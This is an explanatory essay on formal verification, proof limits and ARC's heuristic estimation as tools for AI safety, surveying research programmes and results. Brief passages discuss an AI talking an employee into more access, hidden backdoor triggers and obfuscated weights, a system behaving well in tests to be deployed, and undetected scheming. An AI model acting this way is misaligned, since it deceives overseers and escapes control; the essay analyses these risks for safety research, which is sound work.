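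Outsiders who didn't do the verification need a reason to believe that the proof is about the system in question and not another one, and they may need to check that without seeing the company's secrets. Ammann lists this problem as open in *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan for a British research programme. Better provers do almost nothing to solve it, although they could help with proofs about the design of a secure chip.

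### What people can prove about trained networks

Researchers can prove some properties of neural networks. They often aim to show that small changes to an input can't change the output by much, for example that no slight alteration to a picture of a stop sign makes a network classify it as something else. One method is to calculate the range of values that each part of the network could take when the input changes slightly.

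Consider a tiny network with two inputs, x and y. One unit computes x − y, another computes y − x, and each outputs 0 if its result is negative. The network adds the two outputs. Suppose x and y are both between 0.4 and 0.6, and we want to prove that the sum is never more than 0.25. Each unit's output is between 0 and 0.2, so adding the ranges only proves that the sum is at most 0.4. Splitting the problem into two cases proves the claim. If x is at least y, the second unit outputs 0 and the sum is at most 0.2. If y is larger, the first unit outputs 0 and the sum is again at most 0.2.

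With 100 units that could be on or off, there are up to 2^100 combinations, too many to check one by one. Practical tools therefore use a method called branch and bound, which splits only where the simple ranges are too loose and discards whole groups of cases at once. Researchers compare such tools in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. In *Mathematics for Safe AI*, Dalrymple (2023) cited the competition as evidence that formal methods were starting to work on AI systems with more than 100 million parameters.

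Some published language models have about a trillion parameters, 10,000 times as many, but size isn't the only obstacle. A proof about one picture of a stop sign covers slightly altered copies of that picture but not stop signs in general, because nobody has a formula for which pictures contain one. Physical quantities are easier to describe with formulas. For ACAS X, a system that helps aircraft avoid collisions, researchers proved in 2015 that some of its advice is safe if the planes respond correctly and nothing breaks. They used simulations to study many of the problems that the formal analysis turned up.

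To learn how often a network is right, and not just how it behaves near one input, researchers can try to prove a lower limit on its accuracy. In 2024, Jason Gross and colleagues did this for small transformers, the type of network behind language models. They trained the transformers to pick the largest number in a short list. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, and a computer can run the network on all of them. Checking every list of eight numbers would take nearly 17 million times as much work.

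A compact proof avoids most of this work by using an explanation of how the network works. These networks pay more attention to larger numbers and copy the number they attend to most. If a proof shows that the attention is always strong enough when the largest number exceeds the others by a certain margin, it covers many lists at once. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 trained networks and found that shorter proofs seemed to require a better understanding of the network.

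The main obstacle was small errors with no apparent pattern. Suppose a network has 100 parts, and the explanation of each part is off by up to 0.01. If the errors are random, they mostly cancel, and the total is likely to be around 0.1 or less. A proof has to cover the worst case, where they add up to 1, and that may be too large for the proof to show anything useful. A prover can look for a cleverer argument, but there may not be a short one if the errors really have no pattern. These networks also had an unusually clear specification, since everyone agrees which number in a list is the largest.

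### What people can prove about ordinary software

Proofs about ordinary software are much further along. In 2009, the developers of seL4, a small operating-system core, published a proof that its code was correct. The code was about 8,700 lines of C, and the proof took about 200,000 lines. In a later US military research programme, according to Ammann, seL4 and other verified components withstood sustained attacks by professional hackers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. But verifying each new piece of software took years of expert work, so few developers did it.

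AI has made small proofs of this kind very easy to produce. Yao (2026) tested language models on 423 programming tasks in Lean in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, an MIT master's thesis supervised by Tegmark. Each task gives a formal specification, and the model has to write a program and a proof that the program meets it. In one group of tasks, the programs do arithmetic on very large numbers, as cryptographic software does. The test rejects known ways of cheating, such as adding an axiom or using `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

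OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 24.6 per cent of the tasks with five tries and no step-by-step reasoning. It solved 60.3 per cent when it could reason, search Mathlib and build on its earlier attempts over ten calls, and 95.0 per cent with 50 calls. The ten-call run cost about $65, or 15 cents per task. The arithmetic tasks were the hardest, and the model solved 19.4 per cent of them in ten calls.

The tasks are short and separate, and each comes with its specification already written, so the result doesn't mean that AI could verify 95 per cent of the world's software. In a large program, many parts run at once and depend on each other, and often nobody has written down exactly what the program should do. Yao concludes that researchers need harder tests based on modern code. Still, the model tested was about seven months old when OpenAI and Anthropic announced their largest mathematical results in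 the autumn, so current systems can probably do better.

Verified software would help most with containing AI systems and protecting them from theft. A sandbox, the restricted environment in which an AI agent runs, could come with a proof that the agent can read only the files it has permission to read. Verified software would also have fewer bugs for an attacker to exploit when trying to steal a model. Such proofs would not show that the agent summarizes the files honestly, or that it won't talk an employee into giving it more access.

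### Britain's programme turns to cybersecurity

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government body that funds high-risk research, has run the largest public test of Dalrymple and colleagues' framework. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* puts the programme's budget at £59 million. The programme began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple, the framework paper's lead author. It aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in the physical economy with mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would persuade other countries that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its proposals.

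The programme has since changed course twice. It had set aside £18 million for a new team to train AI systems to write world models, specifications and proofs, but cancelled this part in late 2025, shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explained in an interview with ARIA (2025) that he now expected ordinary commercial models to have many of these abilities soon. The money went instead to software tools for writing and checking formal models.

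ARIA then dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and moved its main demonstrations to cybersecurity. Nora Ammann took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser. According to her May 2026 plan, timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now focuses on making society more resilient. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects to test whether AI can help verify real software and hardware. Their targets range from systems that contain AI agents to code on millions of Android phones.

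Software suits the framework well because the world model can be mostly a description of how a programming language and a processor work. People wrote those rules, so nobody has to discover them by experiment. ARIA says it moved because of the speed of AI progress and the growing danger of AI-assisted cyberattacks, and doesn't cite any failure of physical models. The change still means there will be less evidence about physical systems by the time the programme ends in late 2027.

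Some of that work continues. One team interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical industry and built mathematical models of its supply chains. The first round of physical projects will run to completion. ARIA's *Funded projects* also lists active theoretical work on certifying AI agents in the world, but Kosoy's project on learning theory has closed. Ammann still hopes to reach energy grids and medical devices as the tools improve. For models of the climate, epidemics and the economy, where the causes are uncertain, she suggests the aim may have to change from proving a model correct to checking that it is consistent.

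## What if a safety property is true but has no usable proof?

Even if a developer has an accurate world model and a good specification, and the AI system meets that specification, there may be no proof that anyone can use. Rice's theorem, the theorems of Gödel and Löb, and results about computational hardness all limit what people can prove about programs, and better provers won't remove those limits. These results fall well short of showing that nobody can ever prove an AI system safe, though people sometimes cite them to argue that.

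### No test works for every program

Rice's theorem, from 1953, applies to any property that depends only on what a program does, and that some programs have and others lack. For any such property, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has it.

Suppose someone had a perfect test for whether a program ever deletes a file. For any program H that only does calculations, they could write a new program that runs H and deletes a file if H finishes. The new program is safe only if H runs forever, so the test would also show whether H ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that for every program.

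The theorem doesn't rule out a proof about one program, such as the three-line proof about the medical pump, or a test that sometimes returns "don't know". The chips that Tegmark and Omohundro propose would run only programs that come with a proof, so they would reject some safe programs but never need to solve Turing's problem. Nayebi's result that no algorithm can audit every modified agent is the same kind of limit, and he avoids it by checking only a limited number of steps.

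Rice's theorem doesn't apply to a single pass through a neural network, because the pass always finishes and the network has a finite number of possible inputs. But there can be too many inputs to check one by one. There are 2^10,000 possible black-and-white images of 100 by 100 pixels.

### Systems that reason about themselves

Some programs have true properties that Lean can't prove. For example, a program could search through every possible Lean proof for a proof that 0 = 1, and delete a file if it finds one. If Lean's logic is consistent, the program searches forever and never deletes anything. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system that includes basic arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so Lean can't prove that this program is safe.

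Lean can't prove that its own logic is consistent. A stronger system can, such as Lean with an extra axiom stating that the original logic is consistent, but that system can't prove its own consistency either. This rarely matters in practice, because claims about brakes or sandboxes don't normally depend on whether Lean is consistent.

This problem becomes more relevant when an AI system designs its own successor. Suppose an AI acts only after proving in Lean that the action is safe, and it designs a faster successor that follows the same rule. Before switching the successor on, the AI would try to prove that any action the successor proves safe is safe. But by Löb's theorem, from 1955, if a system can prove "if P is provable in this system, then P is true", it can already prove P. The AI can therefore show that the successor's proof would be right about a particular action only if it can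 already prove that action safe, and it designed the successor to avoid working everything out in advance. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this the Löbian obstacle in 2013.

The AI can avoid this problem by using a stronger logic than its successor's, but each later generation then needs a weaker logic than the one before. It can also check each of the successor's proofs with Lean's kernel as it arrives. People outside the system can assume that Lean proves only true statements, as they already do whenever they rely on a Lean proof.

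Löb's theorem also has a constructive use. Suppose two programs can read each other's code, and each cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will. If there is a proof that both cooperate, each will find it and cooperate. The programs' proof system can prove this if-then statement, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove that both cooperate. The programs then find that proof and cooperate.

### Proofs that are too long or too hard to find

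Suppose we claim that no input makes a network give a forbidden output. If the claim is false, a single bad input disproves it, and anyone can check that input quickly. Finding a bad input is therefore a problem in the class NP. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that, for a common type of network, finding one is as hard as any problem in NP.

Showing that no bad input exists is a problem in coNP, the counterpart of NP. Most complexity theorists believe that the two classes are different. If so, for any efficient proof checker, including Lean's, the shortest safety proofs for some families of safe networks grow faster than any fixed power of the network's size.

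This applies to the worst networks, and developers can try to train ones that are easier to verify. A theorem that needs a long proof in one system can also have a short proof in another. For example, if you put 11 pigeons in 10 holes, at least two must share a hole, which is easy to prove by counting. But Armin Haken showed in 1985 that resolution, a simple method behind many automated solvers, needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of holes.

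For some safe programs, nobody knows a short proof of safety in any system. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns its input into 256 bits that look random. Suppose a program takes a 256-bit input and deletes a file if the input's hash equals a fixed value h. If someone picks h at random, each of the 2^256 possible inputs has a 1 in 2^256 chance of matching it, and the chance that none of them matches is about 1/e, or 37 per cent. In that case the program is safe, but the only known way to prove it is to try all 2^256 inputs.

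Someone could instead pick a secret input and set h to its hash. The program would then have a trigger that only that person knows, and its code would look just like the safe version's.

A reader can see that this program compares a hash with something, and can ask where h came from, but obfuscation could hide even that. Cryptographers study a form called indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program's code without changing what it does. If two programs of the same size behave identically, no efficient observer can tell which one was scrambled. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says that most cryptographers believe this is possible, and concludes that standard analysis of a finished network would be hopeless if someone had deliberately obfuscated its weights.

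That doesn't mean ordinary training obfuscates anything. Someone who watched the program being built could also know about the trigger, just as someone who saw how h was chosen would know whether to worry. This is one reason the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research group that Paul Christiano leads, plans to monitor networks during training instead of examining only the finished networks.

### What the October refutation changed

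3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether n yes-or-no variables can be set to satisfy every condition in a list, where each condition involves at most three of the variables. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that the worst-case time to solve it grows at least as fast as 2^(δn), for some fixed δ above 0. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis by finding a faster algorithm. The refutation came with a Lean proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

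Some arguments about AI safety treated "NP-hard" or "coNP-hard" as if it meant "takes exponential time". For example, *The Alignment Trap* (Jasper Yao, 2025) argues that verifying safety is coNP-complete, so checking a powerful AI could take longer than the age of the universe. But coNP-completeness never implied exponential time without an extra assumption, and the usual one is now known to be false. Yao's argument also concerns a check that works for AI systems able to compute any yes-or-no function on a large set of inputs, whereas a developer only has to verify the system they built.

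The new algorithm affects the length of proofs as well as the time to find them. When it reports that a list of conditions has no solution, the record of its run and the Lean proof that the algorithm works together prove that there is none. In the worst case, these proofs are shorter than people had expected, but they can still be far too long to use. For example, an algorithm that took 2^(n/log₂ n) steps for n variables would refute the hypothesis, but it would need about 2^100 steps for 1,000 variables and 2^50,000 for a million.

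For the same reason, the refutation doesn't by itself break hash functions or obfuscation. Translating the search for a SHA-256 input into 3-SAT would require tens of thousands of variables to describe all the intermediate steps. With 50,000 variables, the example algorithm would take about 2^3,200 steps, which is much slower than trying all 2^256 inputs.

P versus NP and NP versus coNP are still open, and most complexity theorists still expect that some safe networks have no polynomial-length proof of safety. The theorems of Rice, Gödel, Löb and Haken don't rest on any hardness assumption, and neither do the lower bounds on how many questions a debate judge must ask. But arguments that verification is impossible because some problem is hard now need more care, because AI has overturned one of the field's standard hardness assumptions.

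### An estimate in place of a proof

ARC's researchers want to analyse an AI system's parameters to estimate how likely it is to cause a catastrophe, and then train the system to lower that estimate. They call the reasoning behind the estimate a heuristic argument. It can rely on plausible but unproven assumptions, and anyone who finds a fact it leaves out can revise the estimate.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) starts from a detector that reads an AI system's output and returns 1 if the output is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't. The detector's average value over some range of inputs is the probability of catastrophe. Suppose that an analysis of the detector shows that it returns 1 only when three conditions all hold, and that an analysis of the AI system suggests the conditions are independent. If each has a probability of one in a million, the estimate is

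10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Testers who tried inputs at random would need about 10^18 trials to expect to see one catastrophe, which would take about 32,000 years at a million trials per second. But they can estimate the probability of each of the three conditions separately. Running about a million trials for each would take three seconds in total, but the estimates would be rough because each condition would appear only about once. With five minutes of trials, each condition would appear about a hundred times, and each estimate would typically be off by about 10 per cent.

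The estimate depends heavily on the assumption of independence. If the second condition holds half the time when the first one does, the probability of catastrophe is 10⁻⁶ × 0.5 = 5 × 10⁻⁷, half a million times the original estimate. A proof would have to establish independence before using it. A heuristic argument can assume independence until someone finds a reason to doubt it, which makes it easier to produce but riskier to rely on.

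Some dangerous inputs are impossible to find by testing. In *ARC progress update*, Eric Neyman (2025) gives the example of an AI system that behaves catastrophically only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number chosen to be extremely hard to factor. ARC would like to train this behaviour away without anyone having to find the factors. Analysing the system's parameters might reveal that it is checking for the factors.

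### The no-coincidence conjecture

ARC's approach depends on there being an identifiable reason whenever a sensible estimate is badly wrong. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed a similar informal principle, that apparently outrageous coincidences in mathematics happen for a reason. If 3s made up 11 per cent of the digits of pi instead of 10 per cent, he would expect there to be an explanation, even if nobody could turn it into a proof.

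ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* gives a precise version for reversible circuits, whose inputs can always be recovered from their outputs. Let C be a reversible circuit that turns 3n bits into 3n bits. It has property P if no input that ends in n zeros gives an output that also ends in n zeros. The conjecture is that there is a checker V, running in polynomial time, that receives C and a string of advice π, such that:

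- for every C that has property P, some π whose length is polynomial in the size of C makes V accept
- for 99 per cent of random reversible circuits C, no such π exists.

Property P is extremely unlikely to hold by chance. Suppose n is 10 and the circuit shuffles the 30-bit strings at random. About a million inputs (2^20) end in ten zeros, and each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that does too. We would expect 1,024 such cases, and the chance of none is about e^(−1,024), or less than 1 in 10^444. Some circuits have the property anyway, for reasons that are easy to explain. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the zeros at the end into ones, and the advice can contain this explanation.

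The conjecture requires V to reject 99 per cent of random circuits. Without this condition, V could accept everything and the conjecture would be trivial. The condition still allows V to accept some circuits that lack property P, which makes the conjecture much weaker than a claim about proofs. If V had to reject every circuit without P, the advice would amount to a proof, and the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists think is false.

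Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n with no visible pattern. It has about a 37 per cent chance of having property P, by the same calculation as for the hash. V has to accept every circuit of this kind that has the property. But the advice may contain no structural information except that the first n bits never change, which is equally true of circuits of this kind without the property, so V will accept many of those too. The advice is evidence that the property is plausible, and sometimes no better evidence is available.

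ARC cares about the conjecture because a trained network is also surprising. It does far better on its training data than a random network would, and ARC wants to understand why in enough detail to predict what the network will do on other inputs. ARC's researchers may lose faith that networks have explanations of this kind, and change direction, if the conjecture is false. Even if it is true, people might still be unable to find the explanations.

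### Matching random sampling

The matching sampling principle is ARC's standard for a good estimator. Suppose an AI system with parameters θ turns a context c and a random input x into a number, and we want its average over x. ARC's principle is that every type of system has an estimator, and every choice of θ has an explanation at most a constant factor longer than θ, such that for any tolerance ε:

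- the estimator takes at most about as long as running the system 1/ε² times
- its squared error, averaged over random contexts, is at most ε² times the average variance of the system's output
- the estimator is mechanistic.

The first two conditions describe what random sampling achieves. If ε is 0.01, the estimator has to be as accurate as an average over 10,000 random inputs, and take about as long. The contexts are there to prevent cheating, because an explanation that had to work for only one question could just contain the answer.

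ARC hasn't defined "mechanistic" precisely, but its researchers have a working rule of never assuming that behaviour they haven't seen resembles behaviour they have. ARC's example is a question like Pólya's about how many numbers up to 2^30 have an odd number of prime factors. If you check 100 of them and 60 do, a sampling method estimates 60 per cent. A mechanistic method might start by assuming that each number is equally likely to go either way, independently of the others. The 100 results then change the estimate only for those 100 numbers, and the overall figure moves from 50 to about 50.000001 per cent.

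This is the right behaviour if the numbers are like independent coin tosses, and mathematicians had long thought they were, at least roughly. The Riemann hypothesis implies that the difference between the two counts up to N grows more slowly than N raised to any power above 1/2, about as it would for coin tosses. That part of the heuristic argument therefore became a theorem in November 2026. If the numbers had turned out to be mostly odd in this sense, ARC would expect an explanation that the estimator could use.

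The same caution could help with an AI system that behaves well in tests in order to be deployed. Sampling is reliable only if the system's behaviour in tests is representative, and such a system has been selected to behave differently in tests. A mechanistic estimator would have to find a reason in the system's parameters for the good behaviour.

Finding the explanation must also not take too much computation. In another version of the principle, an "explaining" algorithm monitors training and builds the explanation along the way, taking at most about as long as training itself. Even if this doubled the cost of training, ARC would consider the extra expense small compared with the benefit of avoiding a catastrophe.

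### Results on random networks

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gives a method that beats sampling for wide multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with random weights. An MLP is a simple network in which each unit adds up weighted inputs and applies a fixed function to the total, usually one that replaces negative totals with zero. With that function, if a unit's total follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An average over 10,000 random samples would typically miss this by about 0.006, while the formula needs no samples.

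Wu and colleagues extend this calculation to a whole network with random weights. Starting from the distribution of the inputs, they approximate each layer's means and covariances from those of the layer before. They can also track higher-order cumulants, which measure how far the values depart from a joint normal distribution. Tracking more cumulants usually makes the result more accurate but takes longer.

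They prove that for wide networks of fixed depth, and small enough errors, their best method is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. The theorem covers polynomial functions, and they expect it to extend to others. In experiments on networks 256 units wide, they beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* points out that the method is often slower in actual running time because the code hasn't been optimized.

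The results on rare events are the most relevant to safety. The method estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with a typical error below 30 per cent, using about as much arithmetic as 5,695 samples would take. That many samples would usually include no such event, giving an estimate of zero. Researchers could in principle use such estimates to train a network to avoid a disaster that never occurs in its training data.

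But these networks haven't learned anything. In a trained network, a few higher-order cumulants can become important, and the estimator would need information about which ones to track. ARC compares the problem to a proof by induction, with random networks as the base case and each step of training as the inductive step, which it expects to be much harder. Small models can be difficult too. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of models with fewer than 1,500 parameters that remain uninterpreted.

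### A contest that sampling led

In 2026 ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd invited outsiders to do better on random networks. Contestants could use any method and unlimited AI help. ARC wrote in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that it strongly expected the best possible methods to avoid sampling altogether.

The first phase, with $50,000 in prizes, used networks 256 units wide and 32 layers deep. The best methods were mostly variations on sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). A contestant's survey, *A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), suggests why. ARC's method with third-order cumulants did 46 times as well as sampling on 4-layer networks but only 1.3 times as well on 32-layer networks, where it was also unstable. The fourth-order version ran out of memory on a machine with 122 gigabytes. In *Variance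 reduction beats closure refinement*, one team calls the analytic approach "the wrong branch" and reports spending most of its effort on it.

Analysis could still improve sampling. One team calculated the average activity partway through the network and used it to correct the random samples, which improved the result 2.39-fold. However, the survey covers only published methods, and the leading teams had published nothing, so we can't tell from it which approach was best.

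The result is evidence against ARC's expectation for deep networks, but it doesn't contradict the theorem, which applies when depth is fixed and width grows. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error is at most proportional to (L/n)^K, where L is the number of hidden layers, n is the width and K is the highest order of cumulant. The second phase used networks 1,024 units wide and 16 layers deep, partly to make cumulant methods more competitive. This reduced L/n from 1/8 to 1/64, so for third-order cumulants the conjectured bound fell by a factor of 512. These networks are a better test of ARC's methods, but large language models are deep as well as wide, so the methods will eventually have to handle both.

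### What ARC says is missing

ARC's plan needs an algorithm that can detect structure as it forms during training and turn it into advice that improves the estimate. ARC has no non-trivial example of this that it fully understands, and one of its researchers writes that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag". ARC also has only early ideas about how to handle real-world inputs, such as the questions people ask a chatbot, which don't follow a known formula.

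The missing definition of "mechanistic" is a particular problem for AI provers. Someone could write the matching sampling principle's conditions on time and error in Lean, but ordinary random sampling already meets both. Without the third condition, that the method be mechanistic, a prover could satisfy the statement with the method ARC is trying to replace. ARC also plans to detect when a system gets a good result for an unusual reason, but this isn't yet a well-defined conjecture.

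In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) divides ARC's research programme into two bets. The first is that everything a network does has an explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network, which he gives less than even odds. He puts ARC's chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete at about 10 per cent, but thinks the work is worth doing as a backup in case current alignment methods stop working on more capable systems.

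AI provers could already help with several of ARC's narrower problems. They could try to extend the theorem about random networks from polynomials to other functions, prove the conjectured bound in terms of L/n, or find a method that beats sampling in narrow networks. These problems don't require a definition of "mechanistic", because the goal can be a specific algorithm with proven bounds on its error and running time. Neyman also wants estimators for random recurrent networks, which reuse the same weights at every step and can act as general-purpose computers. Finding these estimators is harder, but it might show how to handle structure in general.

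The no-coincidence conjecture is a much worse target. ARC suspects that even if it is true, the standard axioms of mathematics can't prove it, because they may not be able to rule out a circuit that has property P by luck. Refuting it would be at least as hard as proving that NP ≠ coNP, which would also settle the famous open problem of whether P = NP. This is because the conjecture follows from NP = coNP, given the usual assumption that random circuits almost never have property P. A prover could more usefully test particular proposals for V by looking for circuits that have property P but that V can't be made to accept.

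ARC has had some success with other problems of this type. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes estimators that compete with sampling for random versions of three problems: the overlap of half-spaces, the number of solutions to a 3-SAT problem, and the permanent of a matrix. ARC presents the estimators as its own researchers' work. Christiano writes that language models can increasingly automate ARC's technical work, and he is hiring someone to speed this up, but he doesn't name any ARC problem that an AI prover has solved.

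## Is proving the bottleneck, or choosing what to prove?

ARC has several narrow conjectures that an AI prover could attack today, but its main principle depends on the word "mechanistic", which nobody has defined precisely. The rest of alignment theory is also short of both proofs and precise statements to prove, and researchers disagree about which shortage slows the field more. The answer affects how they should spend their money, because more computing time for provers should bring a lot of progress if the main shortage is proofs, but would mostly produce unneeded theorems if it is good definitions.

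### The case for proof

Resolution, a non-profit, is making the largest bet on proof. Researchers from UK AISI's alignment team and Timaeus launched it in June 2026, originally as Sequent, and Irving leads its research. In July it announced a $160 million grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. The base grant is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs.

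Resolution's founders start from the problem that AI agents can produce a lot of research that looks like progress but isn't. People can hand over more of the research only if they can filter out the failures, and both experiments and proofs can serve as filters. Suppose agents propose 100 debate protocols and only one works. A filter that stops nine out of ten bad protocols still lets about ten through with the good one. A second filter that is equally strict but makes different mistakes would leave only about one bad protocol, so a researcher with both filters can supervise many more agents.

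The founders write that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments" and that even a pseudo-proof is worth hundreds. Nobody has measured this, but a theorem about debate covers every lie its assumptions allow, not only the ones debaters tried.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith makes a similar argument. He expects AI to automate research most safely where people can check the results by experiment or formal methods. They can then use large amounts of that research to improve how they evaluate everything else. That leaves conceptual research, which, like philosophy, people can check only by thinking about it. Deciding what "honest" should mean for a neural network is conceptual research.

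Recent discoveries give the argument some support. In August 2026 the evaluation group METR found, in *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?*, that mathematical discovery had clearly sped up, but it found no clear change in seven long-running efforts to make algorithms more efficient, such as training a small language model faster. Results in those efforts are also easy to check, so ease of checking can't fully explain the difference. One of the seven was the exponent of matrix multiplication, which OpenAI settled a few months later.

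### What Resolution plans to do

Resolution expects to begin with something more like ordinary AI-assisted programming, in which people and agents take turns adding to one large piece of work. It doesn't plan to copy DeepMind's run on the Erdős problems, where agents worked alone on a long list of already formulated questions. Experienced researchers will choose the directions, and much of the effort will go into mundane things such as better prompts for coding agents and tools that let a model from one family check the work of another.

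The founders want to prove asymptotic guarantees that assume something about the training process, rather than guarantees for neural networks. They then want experiments that bring real training as close to those assumptions as possible. They call their own theories and proofs "toy", and accept that even a formal proof will leave doubts that a further experiment could reduce. They aren't confident that automation will work in time.

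The first result came in October. *Import AI 478* (Clark, 2026) reports that Resolution used agents to formalize the resolution of singularities, a theorem Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964. Singular learning theory uses the theorem to calculate learning coefficients, because it lets mathematicians change coordinates until a complicated loss function looks like a simple product of powers. For example, setting b = at turns a² + b² into a²(1 + t²). The second factor is never zero, so only the power of a matters near the minimum.

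One researcher worked with agents on two plans, a short one for people to read and a 112-page one that divided the proof into small steps. An orchestrator agent assigned the steps to other agents. The work took about a week, cost an estimated $135,000 and produced about 600,000 lines of Lean, more than Meta's library of 26 textbooks contains. Resolution has already used the result to extend parts of singular learning theory.

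This is good evidence that proofs are getting easier to produce, even for difficult background theory. It doesn't show that agents can find the right theorem to prove, because Hironaka had stated this one 62 years earlier and the long plan closely followed the existing literature.

### The case that definitions are scarcer

Three months before Resolution's launch, David Africa, a researcher at UK AISI, argued in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (2026) that technical execution wasn't the main bottleneck. Africa divides alignment research into four categories.

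| Category | Example | What Africa expected in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Specified technical execution | Proving a lemma when the strategy is clear | Almost fully automated in 6 to 12 months |
| Open-ended technical work | Proving a new property of a debate protocol under new assumptions | Rapid but uneven progress |
| Formalization | Defining "deceptive alignment" well enough to test for it | About twice as fast with AI help, and no big jump within 18 months |
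| Strategic judgment | Deciding whether a research direction is worth pursuing | Probably the last to be automated |

Africa uses "formalization" to mean turning a vague worry into a precise question, which comes before anyone writes Lean. He thinks most of his team's agendas are stuck at this step, since the team says explicitly in three out of five that it hasn't found the right precise questions. AI can suggest 20 possible definitions of a "persona", for instance, but someone has to judge which one captures the important concern. He therefore advises funders to pay for researchers with good judgement instead of people who mainly carry out specified work.

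Five agendas in one team are a small sample, and Africa describes the quantitative evidence on formalization as thin. He also tentatively expected well-defined mathematics to lag behind experimental machine learning by 6 to 12 months, but eight months later AI had helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. That mistake strengthens his main conclusion, because the sooner proofs become easy to produce, the sooner the other steps will limit progress.

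The applicant who sought funding to put alignment results into Lean agreed that the field needs good definitions and conjectures more than it needs proofs. This admission carries some weight because applicants rarely volunteer that their project doesn't address the main shortage. Similarly, *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) says that designing the benchmark is often the hardest part of an alignment experiment. It groups benchmark design with conceptual research because both will be harder to automate than running the experiment.

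Resolution's founders don't really dispute this. They write that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that current models are worse at it than the best human researchers. The remaining disagreement is about how much research would still speed up if proofs were easy to produce.

Whether proving is the bottleneck depends on how an agenda divides its time. Suppose a project takes ten months, seven to find the right definitions and three to prove the theorems. Instant proofs would shorten it to seven months, making it only 1.4 times as fast. If AI also doubled the speed of finding definitions, as Africa expects, the project would take three and a half months. But if nine of the ten months go to proofs, instant proofs would shorten the project to one month. The natural latents conjecture was close to this proof-heavy case, since it had a clear statement 16 months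 before it had a proof. Research on whether training produces honest networks is closer to the opposite case, because nobody has a statement to prove.

### How correct results can support a wrong conclusion

Even many true theorems could leave people with a false picture of whether an AI system is safe. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains how this could happen when AI agents do alignment research for their own successors. The paper sets aside the possibility that the agents are scheming (secretly pursuing a goal of their own). Two of its four authors, Irving and Jacob Pfau, are founders of Resolution.

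The research has to end in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely the next AI is to be scheming. Some of the work towards it is crisp, meaning experts can reliably agree on whether an answer is right. Proving a mathematical result is an example given by Bowkis and colleagues. Other tasks are fuzzy, and human judgement is systematically wrong on some of those, such as deciding how much a laboratory test reveals about a far more capable AI in the real world. If developers train agents on these flawed judgements, the agents will learn to make the mistakes that people don't notice.

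Another fuzzy task is combining the evidence. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest the next AI isn't scheming. To use our own numbers, suppose we initially think scheming is as likely as not, and each study has a 50 per cent chance of detecting scheming if it is there and never raises a false alarm. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten miss scheming is 1 in 1,024, so after ten clean results the probability of scheming is about 0.1 per cent.

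Now suppose all ten studies rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave. The theory has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, and if it is, none of the studies can detect scheming. If it is right, each study detects scheming 56 per cent of the time, so each study's overall detection rate is still 50 per cent. The chance that all ten miss scheming is slightly over 10 per cent, and the probability of scheming after ten clean results is about 9 per cent. The reliability reported in each paper is correct, but anyone who treats the papers as independent will underestimate the risk by a factor of more than 90.

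Checking the papers in pairs might not reveal the problem. For example, suppose the failures of three studies depend on two fair coin tosses. The first study fails if the first coin lands heads, the second fails if the second coin lands heads, and the third fails if the coins match. Any two of these failures are independent, but all three happen together a quarter of the time, rather than the eighth we would expect if all three were independent.

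People also make such mistakes, and most sciences eventually correct them. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for UK AISI's alignment team, points out that alignment researchers may have no safe way to correct theirs. A company that trains an AI to trade can test it with pretend money, then with a little real money, and learn from the losses, but nobody can safely find out that a safety assessment was wrong by releasing a misaligned superintelligence.

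Formal proof would block some steps of this argument and leave others untouched.

| Source of error | Effect of machine-checked proofs |
|---|---|
| Persuasive but invalid proofs | Blocked, because the kernel rejects them |
| Strange mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for | Blocked in proofs but not in definitions |
| Arguments too complicated for people to follow | People can accept the theorem if they understand its statement |
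| Too many results to review | People can skip the proofs but still have to read the statements |
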